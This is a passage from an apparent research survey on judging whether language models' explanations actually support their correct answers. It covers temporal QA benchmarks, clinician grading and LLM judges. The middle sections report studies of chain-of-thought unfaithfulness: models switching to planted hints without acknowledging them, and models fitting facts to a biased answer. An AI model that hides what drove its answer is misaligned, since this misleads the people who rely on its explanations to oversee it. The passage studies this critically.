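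SCoP answered 82.5% of questions correctly on MultiTQ, where facts have single dates, and 76.1% on TimelineCronQ-R, where facts cover periods of time. The best earlier system scored 78.0% on MultiTQ, and the best alternative that Guo and colleagues ran on TimelineCronQ-R scored 63.1%. Without the time conditions, SCoP's scores fell to 44.9% on MultiTQ and 54.1% on TimelineCronQ-R.

Part of that drop may be due to limited space in the model's input. On MultiTQ, the filter reduced the candidates from an average of 437 facts to about 5. Without it, the model receives hundreds of candidates or an arbitrary selection of them, and the right one may be overlooked or left out.

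Like FAITH, SCoP sometimes removes the correct answer. On TimelineCronQ-R, at least one correct answer remained after filtering for 84.9% of questions, but for only 74.7% of the most complex ones. The missing answers could account for well over half of SCoP's mistakes there. Guo and colleagues didn't report how often SCoP answered correctly after removing the supporting fact, so their results don't provide a hidden-error share.

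### Scoring whether documents cover the right period

*TEMPO* scores the search itself. Its 1,730 questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and cover 13 subjects from history to cryptocurrency. Many need evidence from more than one period. For example, explaining how Bitcoin's block reorganisations have changed since 2017 requires documents about both 2017 and recent years.

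GPT-4o judges whether each of the first ten documents helps with the time-related part of the question, and which periods it covers. Suppose that only the documents in first and fourth place help with the Bitcoin question, and both are about 2017. The three main measures would be:

- Temporal relevance is the share of documents that help: 2/10 = 20%.
- Temporal precision rewards a search for putting those documents near the top. At each helpful document, it takes the share of documents so far that help, then averages these shares: (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%.
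- Temporal coverage is the share of the required periods that at least one document covers: 1/2 = 50%.

A fourth measure is an ordinary ranking score, calculated only for questions where the documents cover both periods. DiVeR and ReasonIR, which are designed for searches that require reasoning, did best on coverage. BM25, a standard keyword method, did worst:

| Search method | Temporal relevance | Temporal precision | Temporal coverage |
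|---|---|---|---|
| DiVeR | 41.3% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| ReasonIR | 38.2% | 57.4% | 72.4% |
| BM25 | 11.1% | 24.0% | 32.8% |

Only coverage directly checks whether the evidence fits the period the question asks about. For an ordinary "when" question, GPT-4o's instructions require a document to give specific dates that help answer it, but don't specify the correct period. Precision can also be high when the search finds very little, since a single helpful document in first place scores 100%. The only evidence that GPT-4o judges these things correctly is a few test cases with known results.

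Better evidence had only a small effect on answers in this benchmark. Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 for its answers without any documents, 75.6 with documents retrieved by DiVeR and 80.5 with the reference documents. The researchers suggest that documents from the wrong period misled the model. That is plausible, but they didn't compare documents from the wrong period with documents that were unhelpful in other ways. The small differences also show that answer scores are a poor measure of the evidence, since Llama could apparently answer many of the questions without it.

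### Intensive-care questions tied to measurements

Even if a search finds the right evidence, a model may not use it. *CLIR-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking models to cite their evidence and then by removing or changing it. The benchmark has 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 stays in intensive care. Each question is linked to the time-stamped measurements that settle it and to a rule for working out the answer from them.

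One question asks for the diastolic blood pressure (the lower number in a reading) at the time when the systolic pressure (the upper number) was lowest. A model has to find the lowest systolic reading and then the diastolic reading closest to it in time. The correct option, 11 to 15.1, is far below normal, so a model that guessed from typical blood pressures would more likely choose 59.6 to 67.7.

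An answer counts as supported if it is correct and the cited evidence has an F1 of at least 0.5 against the reference evidence. Here precision is the share of cited measurements that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of reference measurements that the model cited:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference for the blood pressure question consists of one systolic and one diastolic reading, three correct answers could score as follows:

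| Evidence cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Yes |
| The diastolic reading only | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | Yes |
| The diastolic reading and two irrelevant ones | 33% | 50% | 0.40 | No |

A response can pass the threshold without evidence for every required claim. For example, the response that cites only the diastolic reading passes, although it doesn't show when the systolic pressure was lowest.

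Even so, far fewer answers were supported than were correct, in every model family that Nie, Liu and colleagues examined. They conclude that answer accuracy overstates how well models reason about time. Much of the difference may simply be luck, because each question has four options and a random guess is right 25% of the time. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random, its accuracy gives an estimate of how many of its correct answers were guesses:

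| Model | Answer accuracy | Estimated share of correct answers that were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.2% | 33% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 49.1% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.0% | Nearly all |

These are rough estimates, since models also make educated guesses and favour certain options. The scores for the top three are less certain too. Their results for individual tasks are all multiples of one sixtieth, so they probably answered only 60 questions per task, while the full benchmark has about 600.

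A model may also be able to answer some questions from the options alone. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% on questions that ask for the best summary of a patient's record. In the published example, the four summaries are almost identical apart from their numbers, and nearly every number in the correct summary falls between the corresponding numbers in the others. A model could do well on such a question by choosing the summary with the most average numbers.

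### Removing and editing the evidence

To find out whether the measurements matter to a model's answers, Nie, Liu and colleagues compared its accuracy with different inputs:

- **Sufficiency** is accuracy with only the reference evidence, minus accuracy with no patient data at all.
- **Necessity** is accuracy with the full record, minus accuracy with the reference evidence removed from it.

A model that reads the record properly should score high on both, unless the rest of the record reveals the answer. Most model families scored low on both. The low sufficiency scores are more informative, because they show that finding the evidence wasn't the only problem. Even when the models received just the few measurements they needed, they did little better than with none. Qwen3.5 was one exception on the summary questions, where its accuracy rose substantially when it received only the evidence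 and fell when the evidence was missing.

The researchers also edited the evidence so that a different option became correct. If the lowest systolic reading moved to another hour, for example, the nearest diastolic reading could change as well. The models' answers changed as they should have in very few cases:

| Model family | Answers that changed when they should have |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.94% |
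| Qwen3.6 | 1.12% |
| ITFormer | 0.31% |
| Time-series forecasters | 1.14% |

These rates are lower than random guessing would produce. A model that guessed at random each time would pick the right option both before and after the edit in about 6% of cases. The models more likely repeated their original answers, as one would expect if they hadn't detected the edit.

A second result seems to contradict this. When the researchers edited measurements that were irrelevant to the answer, stability was only about 25% for most families and 11.5% for Qwen3.6. Taken literally, harmless edits changed most answers while important ones changed almost none. The figures would make more sense if an answer counted as stable only when it was also correct, since a model that never changes its answer is right about a quarter of the time on these questions.

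The main limitation is that every family in the editing test scored close to 25% on the full benchmark. A model that can't find the lowest systolic reading won't react when someone moves it. The test therefore shows that these models weren't using the evidence, which their accuracy already suggested. It reveals very little about competent models, and GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest model on the benchmark, wasn't among those tested. A more informative version would edit the evidence only for questions that a strong model answers correctly with the record and incorrectly without it.

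### When a true explanation did not produce the answer

Although these results are weak, changing the evidence is the right kind of experiment for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the process behind the answer. Suppose the question about Brazil's president comes with an answer key that names Michel Temer. A model could copy the name, then add that Temer left office on 1 January 2019. The date is true and supports the answer, so the explanation would pass a check of the date against a table or of each step against a knowledge graph, even though the model got the answer from the key. A researcher could detect this by changing the key to "Jair Bolsonaro" and seeing whether the answer changes too.

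*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning written before an answer may not have caused it. It tests this by cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence and having the model answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence or two, the remaining steps probably didn't produce it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. Some hints presented the option as a Stanford professor's choice, and others as the answer in an answer key. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

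This happened in 10,276 cases with hints in text form, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the model as having acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. In the other 30%, the chain of thought gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had apparently changed it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint was an answer from a stolen key, but only 35.5% when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

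These rates depend on the grading method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each method counts as an acknowledgment, since a response can mention the professor's opinion without acknowledging that the model relied on it.

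People who see only the final response would learn much less about the hints. A rough keyword search found mentions of them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Final responses are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, so a missing mention doesn't show that the model was hiding the hint, although Young describes the pattern as systematic suppression.

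All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so scoring only the answers would catch most of these failures. Checking explanations matters more when a hint leads to the right answer, because everything the model writes may then be true. Young cites an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If models behave similarly on factual questions, their explanations of correct answers may be especially unreliable about where those answers came from.

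Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be partly faithful, because any short account of a model's computation has to omit things. In tests on three small models, they took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced each one entirely with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had contributed to some of the answers.

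This is a fair objection to treating every omission as proof that the explanation was invented afterwards. Their other main argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 explanations for each question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor's hint in at least one of them for nearly 90% of questions. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would reach about 90% with 16 samples, so someone who reads one explanation would still usually not learn about the hint. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares beside an option, sampling more explanations made little difference.

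Explanations can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. They looked for pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both, in line with a general preference for "yes" or "no" on that type of question. To justify the two answers, models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film. In those cases, the models seem to have fitted the date to the answer rather than basing the answer on the date.

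One pair of questions shows how an explanation can be true without fully accounting for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, explaining that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. The same facts mean that the salt flat is south of the river, but when the question was reversed, the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example, its explanation was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. The first explanation would pass any check of its facts or logic, and only the reversed question suggests that a bias toward "no" also influenced the first answer.

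Such pairs made up 13.49% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The criteria were strict, so these rates may miss milder cases. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the pairs could instead arise because a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. A model might then reason from a different release date each time, and its explanations would be faithful to how it reached its answers even though at least one of the dates was false.

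## Language models as judges of explanations

Matching a date against a reference is one of the easier tasks for a model judge. Many explanations have no expected title, date or graph path to match, so the judge has to read the whole text and decide whether the explanation is sound. Its judgments are usually compared with those of expert readers, although experts disagree with one another.

### What physicians found behind right answers

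In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has a medical image and five options. They prompted the model to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step and answer. Nine physicians from different specialties graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and could refer to the journal's own answer and explanation.

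GPT-4V chose the right option for 169 questions, or 81.6%. The physicians found a flaw behind 60 of those right answers:

| Part of the explanation | Share of right answers with a flaw in this part |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
| Reasoning | 12.4% |
| At least one part | 35.5% |

The hidden-error share is therefore 35.5%. Joint accuracy is 52.7%, 29 percentage points below answer accuracy. The physicians answered 77.8% of the questions correctly without looking anything up, so an answer-only score puts GPT-4V level with specialists. But nobody graded the physicians' explanations, and some of their correct answers may also have had flawed reasons.

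The flaws vary in seriousness. In one response, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right eye condition but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar one, which is closer to a missing required claim. The 35.5% includes both. It probably also includes parts that the physicians rated only partially correct. That label covers missing minor details, even though the prompt had told the model to be concise.

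### What expert reading costs and how far experts agree

Reading explanations is slow. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that experts took an average of about 62 hours to grade explanations for 500 difficult medical questions, or more than seven minutes per question. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did the same job in 52 minutes for about 80 cents.

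Because of the cost, Jin and colleagues had only one physician grade each question in their main analysis. To measure agreement, they had a second physician grade the 34 questions in general internal medicine. Cohen's kappa (κ), which, like Scott's π, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.47 for the image descriptions. The physicians agreed least about the image descriptions, where they found most of the flaws, so the 27.2% is the least reliable figure in the table.

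Later studies of expert readers have found anything from weak to very strong agreement:

- Two clinicians graded explanations of heart tracings for *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), with a κ of 0.76 for GPT-4o's explanations and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.
- For *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, two assessors rated the quality of the reasoning with a κ of 0.88.
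- Five clinicians rated explanations of predictions about hospital patients for *ClinicRealm* (2026). Their κ ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. Both extremes came from the same set of explanations: the clinicians agreed well on whether these were accurate and safe, and poorly on whether the reasoning was complete.

The last result suggests that some disagreement is about standards rather than facts. Two readers can agree that every statement in an explanation is true and still disagree about how much it should include.

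The newer studies also found many faults. In the heart-tracing study, the clinicians judged 57.5% of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 54.1% of Gemini's 37 to be completely incorrect. Those figures don't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so they don't show how often a right diagnosis came with a faulty explanation. The study of mouth diseases comes closer to showing this. All of Claude Opus 4.7's recommendations for managing the disease were appropriate, but the assessors rated its reasoning as good, the top grade, in only 61% of responses. They gave the reasoning in the other 39% a lower grade, though they rated none of it as poor.

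*Critique of impure reason* (2025) reviews research on medical reasoning by language models. According to the review, clinicians who read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on exam questions found that the model sometimes fixated on the first symptoms and ignored findings that contradicted them, left out standard treatments, or misused laboratory values.

An explanation can differ from the reference without being wrong. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026) reports 52 reasoning defects across 100 kidney-care cases. Of these, 33 were factual errors about drugs, such as an invented cross-reaction between medicines. In the other 19, the model applied stricter safety thresholds than the study did, which can be defensible. Counting all 52 as errors would overstate the number of false explanations.

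### Judges with and without an expert's explanation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the expert readers. Medical professionals first wrote a step-by-step explanation for each of the 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini then graded explanations from twelve models, once with the experts' version to compare against and once without it:

| | Experts | Judge with an expert's explanation | Judge without one |
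|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score for a model | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Highest average score for a model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with the experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's τ) | – | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the reference, the judge gave high scores to nearly everything, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. Similarly, when ChatGPT relied on memory to grade biographies it had written, it rated about 90% of the claims true.

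Some models judge explanations poorly even when they have a reference explanation. Ten models graded the same set of explanations written by Llama 3.3 70B, and all of them could see the experts' versions. The larger judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89.

An inexpensive language model can stand in for expert judges if experts have already written down what a good explanation contains. Experts still do much of the work, but the saving is large because one set of references can be used for every model tested later. As with knowledge graphs, a sound explanation may lose marks if its reasoning differs from the reference.

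Two judges without such a reference may not agree with each other. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Spanish medical entrance exams, an Opus and a Sonnet model from Anthropic labelled 236 explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for correct answers. Their agreement (κ) was 0.65 on the type of reasoning and 0.42 on faithfulness. No clinician checked the labels, so the study can't show which judge was right when they differed.

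Human readers sometimes disagree so much that a model judge can hardly be expected to match them. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), nine physicians compared discharge notes written by different models. Any two physicians preferred the same model in 62% to 74% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. The model judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with individual physicians in 46% to 58%. However, discharge notes are not explanations of answers, and preferences leave more room for disagreement than judgments of fact do.

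### Can a judge notice reasons that are wrong on purpose?

Expert labels are expensive, so Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used a test that doesn't require them. They asked a model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without hinting at the mistake. Their prompt gave the example that two plus two is 4 "because adding two and two gives five". They then showed the response to the same model, asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading, and counted a "yes" as a detection.

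| Model, as both writer and judge | Wrong explanations detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 47% |
| **All** | **79%** |

GPT-4o, the oldest model here, detected every planted error, while GPT-5 missed more than half. The standard errors imply only about 20 to 45 explanations per model, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

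It's less clear what the difference means. If GPT-5 was asked for a wrong explanation but wrote a correct one, GPT-5 would be right to answer "no", but the test would count that answer as a miss. A low rate can therefore come from bad judging or from a failure to write wrong explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro check whether outputs followed the formatting instructions, but told it not to check whether the content was correct. They also left out cases where a model refused to write a wrong explanation.

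In every test in Mancoridis and Hitzig's set, the consistent reply is "yes", so a judge could get 100% by always saying "yes". They acknowledge that their results don't fully separate consistency from this tendency. GPT-5 at least doesn't simply agree every time, since it said "yes" to 91% of the explanations that were meant to be right and 47% of those that were meant to be wrong. An evaluator also needs to know how often a judge rejects a good explanation. One test gives a rough idea. It asks the models for a correct answer with correct reasoning, then asks whether both are correct, and the models said "no" to 17% of these responses. But none of the tests shows a judge good explanations while asking whether the reasoning is wrong, so they can't measure how often that question would produce false alarms.

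Judges were much worse at detecting omissions. When the explanation was meant to leave out a key step, the models caught it only 46% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 23%. The cruzado explanation has this fault because it never mentions that Brazil now uses the real. The clinicians' disagreement over completeness suggests that whether a step is missing is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these misses may be reasonable.

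Planted errors also tend to be more obvious than natural ones. A model that gives the wrong year for the start of a reign usually makes the same error consistently, so it will probably accept that year when it judges its own response. The 79% is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the share of natural errors a model would find in its own explanations.

The paper's title refers to another finding, that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had validated. The comparison covers only nine models, and within any one model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic. But the finding is a useful warning against choosing a judge because it rarely contradicts itself.

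### Fluent reasoning can sway a judge

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) used language models to judge whether answers were correct. The judges were given either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. They had no reference answer and had to reply with one word, "certain" or "uncertain". The factual questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, whose questions need only one fact.

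The table gives the share of *wrong* answers that judges accepted on Natural Questions, worked out from the published rates. The answers came from two different models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Judge | Qwen's wrong answers: answer alone | Qwen's wrong answers: with reasoning | DeepSeek's wrong answers: answer alone | DeepSeek's wrong answers: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
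| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Seeing Qwen's reasoning misled the weak judge but helped two of the stronger ones. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, Qwen placed the song on the wrong album in its reasoning and then gave a wrong name. Such reasoning can mislead a weak judge because each step fits the one before, but a judge that can identify the correct album can treat the mistake as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

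Seeing the reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject more of Qwen's right answers, 44% compared with 9% when it saw the answer alone. Some of that reasoning was presumably bad, so Claude may have rejected right answers because it correctly judged the explanation to be flawed.

Every judge, including DeepSeek itself, was far more likely to accept wrong answers when they came from DeepSeek. Tu and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. This is the most worrying result in the study, because the models that are most important to grade are also the ones that write best.

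To find out what influenced the judges' decisions, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen's reasoning, including one about the Earth orbiting the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong, fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. When the sentences came at the end instead, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39.2%. Making one of the opening sentences false (an orbit of 100 days) had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o than adding the sentences had, lowering its rate from 18.4% to 13.4%.

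These verdicts all concern answers, so an evaluator who has the reference answer doesn't need them. Tu and colleagues didn't test whether judges could grade reasoning. They argue that this is usually harder because it means checking several steps, so a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the explanation reliably. Jin and colleagues found limited evidence of the same link in people. Across their nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more hidden flaws. But each specialty had only one physician and its own questions, so differences between the questions may explain the pattern.

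### Grading an explanation and writing one

There is a more hopeful possibility, that a model can recognise a good explanation it couldn't have written. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested this with 500 artificial series of numbers. In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35, and the model has to say whether there is an anomaly, where it is and how large. A program also wrote three explanations for each series:

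- a correct one, with a rise of 451.5% at step 35
- a partly correct one, with the right step but a rise of 470.4%
- an incorrect one, which denies any significant anomaly and puts the largest change at step 40

Six models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the three, and separately graded each one as correct, partly correct or incorrect:

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the correct explanation | Graded explanations correctly |
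|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models evaluate such explanations much more reliably than they write them. The comparison makes the models look better at evaluating than they are, because a random guess is right a third of the time in the last two columns and almost never in the first. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 graded single explanations no better than chance. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 did clearly better than chance, so the conclusion holds for some models.

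Even their scores may partly reflect style. The correct explanations follow fixed templates, and the incorrect ones are deliberately wordy and hedged, so a judge could often spot the incorrect one without looking at the numbers. A judge does need the data to tell 451.5% from 470.4%. Errors in factual explanations are often like this, with a wrong year in an otherwise normal sentence.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

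A judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might mark an explanation of why Michel Temer is the answer as faulty because the text is short, when the real fault is a false date. Scoring only the judge's verdicts misses this kind of error, just as scoring only a model's answers misses errors in its explanations.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often models that judge which of two responses is better give the same reasons as people. They started with comparisons that people had made and explained in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into a checklist of separate, specific reasons. Each judge then listed its five main reasons and gave a verdict. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one vague complaint couldn't match several points. The score is the share of the human reasons that the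 judge also gave.

One task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. People preferred response B and gave four reasons. Response A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models also chose B:

| Judge | Verdict | Reasons given | Human reasons matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | B (right) | A breaks the limit and omits the name; B omits playing in advance | 3 of 4 |
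| o3-mini | B (right) | B has a heading about the limit, emoji and clear labels | 0 of 4 |

The smaller model gave B credit for a heading about the character limit without checking the length of either response. Across the whole test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but it matched around half as many of the human reasons. Even the best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

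A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad. People don't write down everything they notice, and a judge gets no credit for a valid point they left out. A judge limited to five reasons also can't fully match a checklist of six or seven. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is too strong, because nothing in the test shows an intention to deceive. A judge's list of reasons, like any other explanation, may also not reflect how it reached its verdict.

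The training results are more convincing, because they compare versions of the same judge. Wang and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning, either with a reward for the right verdict alone or with one that also depended on the reasons. The second reward is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them:

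reasons score = (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42

The total reward is this score if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong. These are the shares of human reasons that the judge matched:

| Material | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share that praised the winner without comparing it with the loser rose from 18% to 62%. Such one-sided praise almost disappeared when the reward included reasons. Rewarding only answers similarly worsened the reasoning steps of the small DeepSeek model that Nie and colleagues checked.

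Judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, the larger of two Qwen3 models scored 75.7% after training on verdicts alone and 82.0% after training on verdicts and reasons. The smaller model scored 70.0% and 79.1%. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its own reasoning.

These judges compared responses by preference, mostly on tasks that were not factual questions, but the method would carry over easily. A judge of factual explanations could be required to name the false claim, and its answer would count only if people had marked the same claim. This would be easier to score than a preference, because it is much clearer whether a date is wrong than whether an advertisement is weak.

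### What a judge's mistakes do to the gap

Suppose a model gives 125 responses, of which 100 have the right answer. Of those 100, 30 have bad explanations. A judge reads the 100 explanations and is right 90% of the time on both the good and the bad ones, roughly the accuracy of TDBench's date judge:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad explanation** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
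| **Good explanation** | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| **Total** | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The judge flags 34 explanations, of which 27 are actually bad. The reported hidden-error share is therefore 34% instead of 30%, joint accuracy is 66/125 (52.8%) instead of 56%, and the gap is 27.2 percentage points instead of 24.

The seven false alarms and three misses partly cancel, so the total is only four too high. But about one in five individual flags is false, and all ten errors affect anyone who uses the flags to select examples of bad explanations or to reward checked steps in training.

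How well the mistakes cancel depends on how common bad explanations are:

reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

| True hidden-error share | Reported share | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 30% | 34% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 66% | 95% |

When few explanations are bad, most flags are false alarms. This judge can be expected to flag at least 10% of a model's explanations, even if all of them are good. As models improve, the same judge will therefore increasingly overstate their hidden errors.

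If people have labelled enough explanations to estimate the two rates, an evaluator can turn the formula round:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30

A single accuracy figure is not enough for this, because it doesn't separate false alarms from misses.

Another way is to have people check part of the judge's work directly. Say the judge reads 1,000 correct answers, flags 340 and passes 660. Experts then read 100 random explanations from each group and find that 79 of the flagged ones and 5 of the passed ones are bad. The estimate is:

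(340 × 0.79 + 660 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 30.2%

Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between about 26% and 34%. If the experts had read 200 explanations chosen at random, without a judge sorting them first, the range would have been about 24% to 36%. Zhou and colleagues measured a reading time of about 7.4 minutes per explanation, so reading 200 takes around 25 hours, compared with about 124 hours for all 1,000.

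The labels have to come from the model under test, because a judge's error rates can change with the writer. Suppose two models each explain 30% of their right answers badly. The judge wrongly flags 10% of the good explanations from both. It catches 90% of the first model's bad explanations but only 60% of the second's, because the second writes more persuasively. The judge then flags 34% of the first model's explanations and 25% of the second's, so the second appears nine points better when the two are equally bad. Tu and colleagues found much larger differences than this in how often judges accepted wrong answers from Qwen and from DeepSeek, so it isn't safe to apply a correction worked out on one model's explanations to another's.
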